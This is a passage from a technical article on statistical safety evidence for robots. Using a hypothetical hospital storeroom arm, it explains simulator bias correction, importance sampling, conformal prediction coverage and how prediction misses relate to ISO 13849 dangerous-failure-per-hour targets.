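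Reporting results separately for each type would reveal the problem. In 1,000 simulated trials with this mix, only about 10 are crowded. If none fails, the upper limits on the failure rate are 0.37% for quiet orders and 31% for crowded ones, using 97.5% confidence for each so that both hold together with 95% confidence. With the hospital's mix, the overall limit is 6.5%. If the developers had instead run 500 trials of each type without a failure, both limits would be 0.74%. The overall limit would also be 0.74% for any mix of the two, so a buyer could use the report without knowing how crowded the storeroom will be.

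Kaur notes that zero failures on one distribution put no limit on the failure rate under another, unless something links the two. All the failures could be in situations that the test almost never includes. Developers can check how well the test matches real use by comparing it with records from the place of use. Kaur compared two widely used sets of test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. For the storeroom arm, the developers could compare the number of people in the aisle, their walking speeds and their distance from the arm.

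Two tests of the same simulated arm in *ROBOGATE* show how much the success rate depends on the conditions chosen. The arm succeeded in 33.3% of 10,000 trials spread evenly over a range of weights, friction levels and other conditions, and in 63.9% of 10,000 trials concentrated in conditions where its earlier success rate had been between 30% and 70%. Neither batch reflects how often those conditions occur in a factory, and the pooled figure of 48.6% is only the average of the two equal-sized batches.

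Developers of self-driving vehicles face this problem on a larger scale, because many prefer testing in selected difficult scenarios to driving huge distances. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that developers can't yet use this approach to determine when to stop testing or how much risk remains. Developers often measure the share of possible scenario types they have covered, but full coverage doesn't give the probability of a crash. Zhao and colleagues propose estimating the probability of failure per scenario, weighting each type by how often it occurs in real use, as in the storeroom calculation. They acknowledge that these frequencies are hard to estimate and change over time, for example when roads are built.

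They also argue that testing difficult scenarios does not always make a vehicle safer. Suppose a fault affects only one of 20 types of situation in the storeroom, and the developers can run 1,000 trials. The developers could sample situations at their real frequencies or run 50 trials of each type.

| Where the fault is | Chance of missing it at real frequencies | Chance of missing it with 50 trials per type |
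|---|---|---|
| A type that makes up 1% of orders, where the arm fails 2% of the time | 82% | 36% |
| A type that makes up 40% of orders, where the arm fails 0.5% of the time | 14% | 78% |

The even split is better at finding the rare fault, but the common fault causes ten times as many failures in use. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years on average. Fixing many such faults would hardly change the failure rate.

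### What the simulator leaves out

Even with independent trials and a realistic mix, the simulator may get the physics wrong, especially the physics of contact. Abuelsamen explains that a robot's finger either touches an object or doesn't, and can push but not pull, so the equations of motion change form whenever contact begins or ends. Simulators solve these equations approximately and may let solid bodies overlap slightly. A simulated gripper could therefore hold a box that the real one would drop.

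The robot's motors and sensors can also differ from their simulated versions. A real motor heats up and has electrical limits, and *HolidayFactory 1.0* includes both in its model. Lighting and surface textures affect what the cameras see, and a learned policy can be sensitive to small changes in either.

People are even harder to simulate. If the storeroom's simulated staff follow programmed paths, they never jump back when the arm moves suddenly or lean in to see why it has stopped. A collision caused by such a reaction can't occur in the simulator, however many trials the developers run.

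A policy that succeeds in one simulator can fail in another. In *ROBOGATE*, a version of NVIDIA's GR00T policy succeeded in 97.65% of trials in the simulator used for its training tasks and in none of 68 industrial scenarios in another simulator. The paper attributes this gap to the change of simulator, but some of the 68 scenarios were deliberately difficult, so a change in the test distribution may explain part of it.

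In their 2025 paper, Zhao and colleagues show why more simulated trials don't solve the problem. They split the difference between a simulated estimate and a real one into three parts:

simulated estimate − real estimate = (simulated estimate − simulator's true rate) + (simulator's true rate − real true rate) + (real true rate − real estimate)

More simulated trials shrink the first part, and more real trials shrink the third. The second part, the simulator's bias, changes only if somebody improves the simulator. A billion simulated trials with no drops would put the limit at 3 drops per billion, even if the real gripper drops 1% of boxes.

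They suggest testing whether the simulated and real failure rates agree within a chosen tolerance. In their invented example, a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The developers want 95% confidence that the two rates agree to within 2 percentage points, but the data support only 83%. After improving the simulator, the developers reach 95% and run 50,000 simulated scenarios. Adding the 2-point tolerance gives a 90% interval of 0.7% to 5.0% for the real near-miss rate.

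The 500 road scenarios alone give a narrower 90% interval, from 2.1% to 4.7%. The 50,000 simulated scenarios added nothing in this example because the tolerance was too wide. For the storeroom arm, a tolerance of 2 percentage points would be more than six times the limit it was meant to support.

### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use real trials to measure and correct the simulator's bias. They run the robot in a small number of real situations, recreate each one in the simulator, and run the robot there too. They then run many additional trials in the simulator only. The simplest version of their estimate is

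estimate = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

The first term is the average score in the *N* additional simulated trials. The second is the average difference between the real score *Y* and the simulated score *f* over the *n* pairs.

Suppose the developers of the storeroom arm run the same 60 orders on the real arm and in simulation. The real arm delivers 45 of them (75%) and the simulated arm delivers 51 (85%), so the simulator overestimates the delivery rate by 10 percentage points. If the simulated arm then delivers 87% of 2,000 additional orders, subtracting that difference gives a corrected estimate of 77%.

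The correction removes the bias on average, however poor the simulator is, as long as the paired and additional situations are random draws from the same distribution. But its precision depends on the simulator, because additional simulated trials reduce the uncertainty in the first term only. The uncertainty in the second term depends on the number of pairs and on how much the differences vary between pairs. The method therefore reduces the number of real trials needed only if those differences vary less than the real scores.

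Badithela and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them on a plate or in a box. They collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They gave partial credit for incomplete attempts, such as 0.5 for a grasp alone. They used 60 pairs and up to about 2,100 additional simulated objects. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, while the other, π0, is a general-purpose policy that they had trained further on seven objects.

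| Policy and test | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the tomato policy, 700 additional simulated trials reduced the width of the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16. More simulation helps only up to a point. In a test with π0 that reused the simulated objects to reach 50,000 trials, the paper's main method stopped improving after about 5,000 trials.

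Comparing averages isn't enough, as the last row of the table shows. The arm averaged 0.98 in reality and 0.93 in the simulator, but the simulator's scores had almost no relation to the real ones, so it couldn't predict which situations would cause trouble. A report that uses a simulator as evidence should therefore give the results pair by pair, or at least the correlation.

The additional simulated objects came from a different collection than the real ones. Badithela and colleagues removed objects with no real counterpart, but they would have preferred to draw both sets from one large collection. In the π0 test with four positions, the average simulated score was 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the additional ones, so the two sets may not have matched exactly, and the correction can't remove error caused by such a mismatch.

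Pairing also can't lower the limit after zero failures. If the storeroom arm completes 60 paired trials with no collision in reality or in the simulator, the 95% upper limit on its real collision rate is 4.9%, the same as for 60 real trials alone, because something the simulator leaves out could cause all the real collisions. Only an assumption about the simulator's accuracy could lower the limit. Paired trials are more useful for task completion, or for measurements such as the smallest distance between the arm and a person.

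*Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) has the same restriction but uses simulators differently. Its method tests each candidate value of the real success rate by betting against it as the real trials come in, and rejects the value once the winnings are large enough. The simulator is used only to choose the size of the bets, so the resulting confidence interval is valid however good or bad the simulator is, but a better simulator makes it shrink faster. Evaluators can also stop after any number of real trials without losing the stated confidence.

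### Sampling dangerous cases on purpose

Ordinary sampling spends most of its trials on situations where nothing happens. Importance sampling runs the dangerous situations more often than they occur in use, then gives each result a weight to correct for this:

estimated failure probability = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) × ℓ(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of situation *x* in real use, *q*(*x*) is its probability in the test, and ℓ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

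Suppose 1% of orders are crowded, the arm collides in 2% of those, and it never collides in quiet orders. The true collision probability is 0.02%. About 10 of 1,000 ordinary trials would be crowded, and there is an 82% chance of seeing no collisions. The developers instead make half of the 1,000 trials crowded and see 10 collisions. Each collision has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 10 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.02%. Ordinary sampling would need about 50,000 trials to produce 10 collisions.

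Reporting the unweighted rate of 1% would make the arm look 50 times worse than it is, so readers need the real mix, the test mix and the weights as well as the final estimate.

The weighted results are no longer simple passes and failures, so the Clopper-Pearson formula doesn't apply. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a replacement:

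upper limit = Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

Here *Z̄* is the weighted estimate, *V* is the variance of the weighted results, *W* is the largest possible weight and 1 − β is the confidence level. To keep *W* small, they always draw a share of the trials from the real mix. If a share *a* of the trials comes from the dangerous cases and the rest from the real mix, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − *a*).

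In the storeroom example, the largest weight is 1.98, for a quiet order, and the 95% limit is 1.7%. That is much higher than the 0.30% limit from 1,000 ordinary trials without a failure, even though the estimate of 0.02% is exactly right. Almost all of the limit comes from the last term of the formula, which allows for failures in quiet orders, where a single collision would have raised the estimate from 0.02% to 0.22%. Targeted sampling can give a good estimate from a small test, but proving a low limit takes many more trials.

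Dietrich and colleagues used a million simulated trials of a drone that had to stay within a range of heights. Their upper limit on the failure probability was 1.38%, while ordinary sampling gave 1.43% and the true probability was about 1.37%. The gain was small partly because the program that searched for dangerous conditions missed some of them.

Missing a dangerous region can do much more damage than this. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, analyse a system that fails at both extremes of a bell curve, but whose testers know about only one of them. Suppose the storeroom arm collides with people who walk at least 4 standard deviations faster than average or at least 3 standard deviations slower. The developers know only about the fast walkers, so they centre their trials on a speed 4 standard deviations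 above average.

Fast walkers account for a collision probability of 0.003%, and slow walkers for 0.135%. When the trials are centred on fast walkers, the chance that any one trial includes a slow enough walker is about one in a trillion, so the estimate settles at 0.003%, about 44 times too low. The usual check, which measures how much the weighted results vary, does not detect this error, because every failure in the sample is of the kind the developers expected.

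Automated searches have the same weakness. According to *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024), learned search methods tend to concentrate on some kinds of failure and miss others. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) adds that importance sampling needs many examples of failure to learn where to search. The storeroom arm has produced none. Developers can start by searching for a milder event, such as passing within 50 centimetres of a person, and reduce the distance in stages until only contact counts. But this could lead the search away from failures that have no near misses, such as a box slipping from the gripper.

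Long tasks make the search harder because the dangerous situation may depend on a whole sequence of events. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) let the sampling change with the system's state during a trial. Their estimates were more accurate than those of earlier methods on four test systems.

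Arief and colleagues try to avoid underestimating the probability of failure by learning a region that contains every failure and calculating the probability of the whole region. This gives an upper limit, but their guarantee requires that any situation more extreme than a failure is also a failure. That may be true of a car following too closely, but it is less likely in a storeroom, where the arm might avoid both a person standing still and a person running, yet hit one who hesitates.

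A reader can look for signs of a missed region by checking where failures occurred in the ordinary trials. If any occurred outside the region the developers targeted, their search was incomplete. If none did, failures could still be possible there, and the fewer ordinary trials there were, the higher the rate of those failures could be.

Reweighting corrects the mix of situations but not the simulator's errors. The certification company DNV discusses the method of Dietrich and colleagues in its article *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. It says the resulting limit holds only if the simulator and the assumed operating conditions are realistic enough. Developers could use the search to choose which situations to repeat on the real arm, with a dummy in place of the person.

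## Checking what prediction coverage promises

The 95% coverage of the storeroom arm's predictions depends on how large the predicted regions are. A circle covering the whole storeroom would never miss, but it would leave the arm nowhere to move. Many developers set the size with conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2005. Reports often quote the method's mathematical guarantee about coverage without stating the conditions it depends on.

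### Sizing the region

The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs recordings that the developers did not use to train the predictor. These are the calibration data. For each recording, the predictor makes a forecast, and the developers measure how far the person actually was from the forecast position. They sort these *n* errors and pick the one with rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the share of misses they will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. That error becomes the radius of the circle the arm draws around every later forecast.

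With 19 recordings, the sorted errors might be 4, 6, 7, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 18, 20, 22, 25, 27, 31, 36, 44 and 70 centimetres. For 90% coverage the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the radius is 44 cm. For 95% the rank is 19 and the radius is 70 cm. For 99% the rank is 20, but there are only 19 errors. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) sets the radius to infinity in this case, since 19 errors are too few to support a finite radius at that coverage.

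The guarantee comes from ranking the next forecast's error together with the 19 recorded ones. If these 20 errors are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution, the new error is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 smallest, in which case the person is inside the 44 cm circle. The guarantee does not depend on how good the predictor is, although a poor predictor produces larger circles.

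The rank exists only if *n* is at least 1/α − 1. For 99.99% coverage, α is 0.0001, so the developers need at least 9,999 calibration cases. With exactly 9,999, the radius is the largest calibration error, so a single unusual recording, such as one of a person tripping over a trolley, could determine it. If a report claims 99.99% coverage from 2,000 recordings, its developers have either assumed something further, such as that the errors follow a bell curve, or made a mistake.

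### The luck of one calibration set

The guaranteed 95% is an average over random draws of both the calibration recordings and the new case, which statisticians call marginal coverage. But developers normally calibrate once and then use the same radius for years. If their recordings happen to contain unusually small errors, the circle will be too small for as long as they use that radius.

For a fixed calibration set of independent cases, the true coverage follows a beta distribution, which Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, write as

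coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋

With 1,000 calibration cases and α = 5%, *l* is 50 and true coverage follows a Beta(951, 50) distribution. Its mean is 95.0% and its standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points. About 48% of such calibration sets give a true coverage below 95%.

| Calibration cases | Range of true coverage in the middle 90% of calibration sets, for a 95% target |
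|---|---|
| 100 | 91.1% to 98.0% |
| 1,000 | 93.8% to 96.1% |
| 10,000 | 94.6% to 95.4% |

Developers who want a guarantee for their particular calibration set can pick a higher rank. With 1,000 cases, using the 962nd smallest error instead of the 951st gives at least 95% coverage with 95% confidence. This is equivalent to using the Clopper-Pearson upper limit, which is just under 5% for 38 misses in 1,000. A simpler but cruder correction adds √(ln(1/β)/(2*n*)) to the coverage level, where 1 − β is the confidence. In this example, it would require the 990th smallest error.

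Lee, Han and Chung (2026), in *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, measured the effect of the simpler correction. They simulated a car following another car whose braking was not known in advance. In each of 10,000 trials, they drew a new calibration set of 10,000 accelerations and kept it fixed for the whole trial. They wanted at least 85% of the calibration sets to give the car at least an 80% probability of staying safe over 10 time steps. Only 52.23% of trials met that 80% level with the ordinary rank, compared with 99.97% with the correction.

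In exchange, the following car had to allow for braking of 2.10 m/s² instead of 1.56 m/s². The overshoot from 85% to 99.97% suggests the correction was larger than necessary. Unlike a real car, the simulated lead car also drew a new, independent acceleration every hundredth of a second.

### Single moments and whole paths

Suppose the arm predicts a person's position at 20 moments over the next second, with 95% coverage at each. By the union bound, the chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the 20 separate chances. That sum is 20 × 5% = 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing about the whole path. The share of paths that stay inside their circles throughout would be 95% if all the misses fell on the same 5% of paths, 36% if misses were independent, and zero if every path had exactly one miss.

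There are two common ways to cover the whole path. One is to divide the allowed miss rate among the moments. For 95% coverage over 20 moments, each moment needs 99.75% coverage, which takes at least 399 recorded paths. The other way is to score each recorded path by its largest prediction error at any moment and calibrate on those scores, for which 19 paths are enough. But the resulting single radius will mostly reflect the last moments, which are hardest to predict, so the circles for the first moments will be far too wide. Developers can reduce this problem by dividing the prediction error at each moment by its typical size, estimated from other recordings.

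*Safe-Ballbot* (Vu and Nguyen, 2026) simulates a robot that balances on a ball and steers around moving obstacles. Every tenth of a second, the robot predicts each obstacle's position at 25 steps over the next 2.5 seconds. Each prediction includes a region meant to contain the obstacle 90% of the time at that step, considered separately from the others. The region's radius grows from 1.7 cm at the first step to 61 cm at the last.

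Without the circles, the robot collided in 7 of 30 random runs, each with two obstacles. With them it collided in none, although the 95% upper limit on the collision rate is still 9.5%. In a single 90-second run among three obstacles, the circles reduced collisions from three to one. Vu and Nguyen attribute the remaining collision to the fact that coverage holds per step and per obstacle, not for a whole run. The robot made about 67,500 step predictions in those 90 seconds, so at 90% coverage about 6,750 would be misses.

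Vu and Nguyen calibrated with 4,000 errors, but took 20 from each of only 200 simulated obstacle paths. As with repeated scenes, the effective sample size is smaller than 4,000, so the true coverage can vary more than the beta distribution for 4,000 cases implies. A report should give the number of separate people or paths as well as the number of predictions.

### Easy and hard situations

Marginal coverage also averages over situations. If 80% of the arm's predictions concern quiet aisles and 20% concern crowded ones, coverage of 99% in the quiet aisles and 79% in the crowded ones averages to 95%. The guarantee holds, but about one in five predictions is wrong in the crowded aisles, where people are most likely to be within the arm's reach.

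The remedy is to calibrate each type of situation separately, which gives crowded aisles their own radius. Each type then needs enough recordings of its own, and somebody has to choose the types in advance. No calibration can guarantee 95% coverage in every situation that might be thought of later.

The same averaging applies to predictions about the robot itself. In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) calibrate how far a robot strays from its planned path, using one score for each planning problem (a start, a goal and a set of obstacles). They stress that their guarantee holds on average over problems drawn from the same distribution, not for any particular problem.

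Predictions with a small share of misses can also leave out a whole region of space. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) points out that an estimate of all the states a system can reach may leave out very little probability and still miss a place far from everything it includes. In the storeroom, that place could be a side door that people use once in 1,000 crossings. The developers would have a 37% chance of never seeing anyone use it in 1,000 recordings.

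Finding every such place is much harder than covering most of the probability. Liu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed to come within distance *r* of every reachable state grows in proportion to (1/*r*)ᵈ, where *d* is the number of dimensions. In six dimensions, halving *r* takes about 64 times as many samples.

### The target and the measured share

In a report, "95% coverage" may mean the value of 1 − α that the developers chose, or the share of test cases in which the person was inside the region. Only the share of test cases is evidence of how the predictor performed, and only if those cases played no part in the calibration. If developers count hits on the calibration data instead, they will find 951 out of 1,000, because they used the 951st smallest error as the cutoff.

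The storeroom arm's 4,750 out of 5,000 is a measured share, so it has a margin of error. That margin would be plus or minus 0.6 percentage points if the predictions were independent, but much wider if they all came from a few minutes of recordings.

A close match between measured and target coverage can still be weak evidence. Vu and Nguyen measured coverage of 89.3% to 91.0% across the steps, against a target of 90%. They generated the test paths in the same way as the calibration paths, so the match confirms the calculation but doesn't show that real obstacles move like the simulated ones. When they made an obstacle turn more sharply than those in the calibration data, the robot hit it despite the circles.

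Measured coverage far above the target can also be a problem. Natraj and colleagues found coverage above the target in every test, with the largest excess where their model of the robot was least accurate. The larger prediction regions left less room for a path, so the planner solved fewer problems.

### From coverage to a limit on collisions

A buyer wants to know about collisions, which prediction coverage does not measure directly. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) provided a four-step argument connecting the two, and much of the later work builds on it.

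1. Calibrate the circles so that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the person stays inside all of them for the whole path. Lindemann and colleagues do this by allowing an error of δ/*T* at each of *T* moments.
2. At each moment, require the robot to keep a distance from the predicted position of at least the circle's radius plus a safety clearance.
3. If the person is inside the circle, the true distance between robot and person is then at least the clearance, by the triangle inequality.
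4. A violation of the clearance therefore requires a miss, so its probability is at most δ.

With a radius of 44 cm and a clearance of 50 cm, the arm stays 94 cm from the predicted position. If the person is 30 cm closer to the arm than predicted, the arm is still 64 cm away from them.

Coverage gives only an upper limit on the collision rate, because a collision requires a miss. The true rate may be far below δ, since misses rarely cause collisions, as Thumm and colleagues' replayed prediction failures showed. A report can correctly say that 95% joint coverage limits collisions to 5% of runs, but no hospital would accept a limit of one collision in 20 runs. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 through coverage alone would require 99.99% coverage of whole paths, and so at least 9,999 recorded paths.

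The argument also assumes that the robot always finds a path that avoids every circle. Lindemann and colleagues state this condition in their theorem and acknowledge that it may fail because the circles are larger for predictions further ahead. Replanning at every step helps, since the robot can then rely on the smaller circles for the next moment. But a crowd may still leave no gap, and stopping may leave the robot in someone's path.

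Vu and Nguyen handled this by letting the planner break the distance rule, with a large penalty, when it had no alternative. It did so at 329 of 7,200 replanning moments (about 5%), and the four-step argument doesn't apply to those. They occurred mostly when an obstacle's growing circle closed in on the robot, so they aren't a random 5%. A report that uses the argument should include how often the planner found no safe path and what the robot did then.

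A coverage guarantee over all runs may not hold when developers count only the runs in which the planner finds a path. Suppose joint coverage is 95% over all runs, but the planner finds a path in only half of them. All the misses could fall in that half, so up to 10% of the runs that the robot carries out could end in a collision. In general, the limit is δ (here 5%) divided by the share of runs in which the planner finds a path. Natraj and colleagues calculated both coverage and task completion only over runs in which the planner returned a path. Coverage stayed above the target in their tests, but a guarantee averaged over all runs does not ensure this.

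### When people react to the robot

Lindemann and colleagues also assume that the robot's movements do not change how people move. They consider this roughly true of a self-driving car that behaves cautiously around pedestrians. The assumption is doubtful for the storeroom arm because the developers recorded the staff without the arm in the room. If staff step back from the arm when it moves, or reach past it when it is slow, their movements will not be exchangeable with the recorded ones.

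Recording new data with the arm present doesn't completely solve the problem. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a chicken-and-egg problem. The developers use the new recordings to calculate a new radius, which changes the robot's path. People then react to the changed path, so the recordings are out of date again.

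Their method starts with a radius so large that the robot is safe however people react. The robot runs many times with this radius, and the developers calibrate on what people did. Before they let the robot use a smaller radius, they add an allowance for how much people's paths could change in response to the new plan. When the newly calibrated radius *q* is smaller than the current one, a simple version of the rule is

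next radius = (q + κ × current radius) / (1 + κ)

Here κ is an upper limit on how far people's paths can shift for each metre the radius changes. In a simulation with drones, the first radius was 8 metres, κ was 0.6 and the first calibration gave 1.31 metres. The next radius was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres. After five rounds the radius had fallen to about 1 metre.

In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, this rule kept coverage of the whole path at the 90% target while the radius shrank to about 0.78. Of the simpler rules tested, recalibrating after each round without the allowance let coverage drop to nearly zero in the early rounds before it recovered. Calibrating only once, with a radius of about 0.54, also left coverage near zero.

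These sharp drops are in coverage, which doesn't measure injuries. The simulated pedestrian always moves away from the car, and by design, the predictor doesn't account for this, so many of the misses may have been pedestrians moving out of danger. In the drone simulation, no run had a collision under any of the rules, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves.

The guarantee also depends on κ. It assumes that a small change in the robot's motion causes at most a proportionally small change in people's paths, and nobody knows the right proportion for hospital staff. Someone may ignore the arm up to a certain speed and jump back when it moves faster. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating the sensitivity from data, but then the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the estimate. Their proof that the radius converges requires κ below 1/3, so it does not cover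 the drone result, which was observed with κ at 0.6.

Binny and Dixit also alternate between running the robot and recalibrating, but without such an allowance. They prove that the process converges if people's behaviour and the radius respond weakly enough to each other. Their guarantee applies only once the process has converged, so the robot runs without one during the earlier rounds, which would be acceptable in a simulator but not among staff. In simulations with two and three moving agents, their method improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods.

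A report on a finished product can use a simpler solution. Tabbara and colleagues first use conformal prediction to decide when a robot should switch from its normal controller to a safer one. They acknowledge that switching changes the situations the robot encounters, which may break exchangeability. They therefore freeze the resulting policy, run it from new starting points, and calibrate again on whole runs. The storeroom developers could do the same with the final arm and real staff. If they later changed the arm's speed or policy, they would have to repeat the runs.

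The guarantee also fails when the robot is used in an environment that differs from the one used for calibration, even if the robot itself is unchanged, as Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026) note in *When Environments Shift*. They use a generative model to represent the new environment and widen the prediction regions to allow for the model's errors.

Another approach is to adjust the radius during operation, widening it after each miss and narrowing it slightly after each hit. This method, adaptive conformal inference, needs no exchangeability. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, use it for robots whose learned model of the world may be wrong. After *T* steps, the observed miss rate differs from the target α by at most

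(max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (Tλ)

where λ is the size of the adjustment. With a target of 5% and λ = 0.05, the difference after 1,000 steps is at most 2 percentage points. However, this is a promise about the average over time. All the misses could occur in the one minute when somebody is standing next to the arm.

### Two bounds from the same clean trials

When Tabbara and colleagues recalibrate on whole runs, they score each run by its smallest safety margin. For the storeroom arm, this could be the smallest distance between the arm and a person. Suppose the lowest score in *N* = 1,000 trials is 12 cm. By the argument about ranks, the next trial has a 1 in 1,001 chance of having the lowest score of all 1,001. A collision would score below 12 cm, so conformal prediction bounds the chance of failure at 1/(*N* + 1), or 0.10%. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and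 Conformal Prediction* (2023) derives a bound of this form for learned safety boundaries, and another that holds with a stated confidence.

The rule of three gives 0.30% for the same 1,000 trials. Both figures are correct and come from the same distribution. Let *r* be the true probability that a future trial comes closer than the closest trial so far. Its value depends on which *N* = 1,000 trials the developers happened to run, and the chance that *r* exceeds a value *x* is (1 − *x*)ᴺ. The mean of *r* is 1/(*N* + 1). The rule of three approximates the 95th percentile of *r*, which is the value of *x* that solves (1 − *x*)ᴺ = 0.05.

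The lower figure is therefore the average *r* the developers would get if they repeated the whole test many times, and *r* would stay within the higher figure in 95% of those tests. In about 37% of them, *r* would be above 1/(*N* + 1). The number of trials needed also differs between the two figures.

| Claim | Clean trials needed on average, from 1/(*N* + 1) | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence |
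|---|---|---|
| At most 5% | 19 | 59 |
| At most 1% | 99 | 299 |
| At most 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| At most 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

The bound 1/(*N* + 1) averages over all the records an arm could produce, so it doesn't limit the chance that an arm with a clean record fails its next trial. An arm that collides in 1% of trials will very rarely complete 1,000 without a collision, but if it does, its chance of colliding in the next trial is still 1%. The average bound holds because such lucky records are rare, and it doesn't protect a buyer whose arm has one. With a uniform prior on the arm's failure rate, the probability of failure in the next trial given a clean record is 1/(*N* + 2). This is close to 1/(*N* + 1), but it is conditional on the record and depends on the prior.

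Which bound to use depends on how often the developers calibrate. If a manufacturer installed the arm in 500 hospitals and ran 1,000 separate calibration trials in each, lucky and unlucky calibrations would largely cancel out, and 0.10% would be a fair figure for the average hospital. If it ran 1,000 trials once and copied the result to all 500, a lucky or unlucky calibration would affect every hospital, so the report should use 0.30%.

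## From missed predictions to dangerous failures per hour

Safety standards for machines set limits on dangerous failures per hour, so a manufacturer needs more than a coverage figure to show that a robot meets them. Thumm and colleagues calculated an hourly limit from the prediction errors of a vision system. They also reported coverage, simulated failures and a hardware test separately, so readers can check how the numbers relate to each other.

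The system protects one person working near a robot arm. Cameras estimate the positions of 13 of the person's joints 25 times a second. A neural network uses the last 50 poses (2 seconds) to predict the next 10 (0.4 seconds). Each predicted joint position has a spherical conformal region around it. A safety program called SARA shield then works out the space the robot would sweep during its next short movement and while braking to a stop. If this space overlaps the space the person could occupy, the robot doesn't start the movement. It continues with the last plan that passed the check, which always ends in a stop.

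### The hourly target

The ISO 13849-1 standard covers the parts of a control system that perform safety functions, such as stopping a robot when somebody comes too close. It grades them by performance level, from a (the lowest) to e (the highest). Each level corresponds to a range of PFH_D, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. The ranges below come from Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*, and the last column converts them to years of continuous operation.

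| Performance level | PFH_D | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

*Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), from the German accident insurance association DGUV, notes that the standard's current edition shortens the measure's name to PFH and calls it an average frequency instead of a probability. The change has no technical effect, so reports may use either name.

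Thumm and colleagues aimed for level d, the usual target for robots that work near people. This level requires a PFH_D below 10⁻⁶, and they wanted 99.999% confidence that the robot met it. Showing this by running the robot would take about 11.5 million hours, or 1,300 years, without a dangerous failure.

### Splitting a dangerous failure into a miss and a contact

They avoided such a long test by treating prediction failures (F) and dangerous failures (D) as separate events. F means that at least one joint is outside its region at one or more of the 10 predicted moments, and D means contact during a movement that the safety check had passed. As in Lindemann and colleagues' four-step argument, D can't happen without F, so the probability of D at any one check is

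P(D) = P(F) × P(D | F)

where P(D | F) is the probability that a prediction failure leads to a dangerous failure. SARA shield repeats its check every 4 milliseconds, so an hour contains *N*_h = 3,600/0.004 = 900,000 checks. Multiplying by this number gives the expected number of dangerous failures per hour:

PFH_D = N_h × P(F) × P(D | F)

The multiplication doesn't require the checks to be independent, because expected counts add up even when events are related. If one contact lasts for several checks, the formula counts it several times and overstates the danger.

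With so many checks an hour, P(D | F) has to be extremely small. Suppose the storeroom arm also ran 900,000 checks an hour, 5% of its predictions were misses, and one miss in 10 million led to a contact. It would have 0.0045 dangerous failures an hour, or one every 222 hours. With the same predictor, the arm would get below 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour only if fewer than one miss in 45 billion led to a contact.

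### How often the predictions fail

Thumm and colleagues estimated P(F) using Human3.6M, a public collection of recorded human motion. They trained the network on five people, calibrated it on half the recordings of a sixth, and tested it on a seventh. They cut the test recordings into overlapping windows, which contained the 436 prediction failures.

Consecutive windows share 49 of their 50 input poses, so one odd movement can cause a whole run of failures. The researchers therefore replaced the number of windows with an effective sample size:

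effective sample size = number of windows / (2L), where L = 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)

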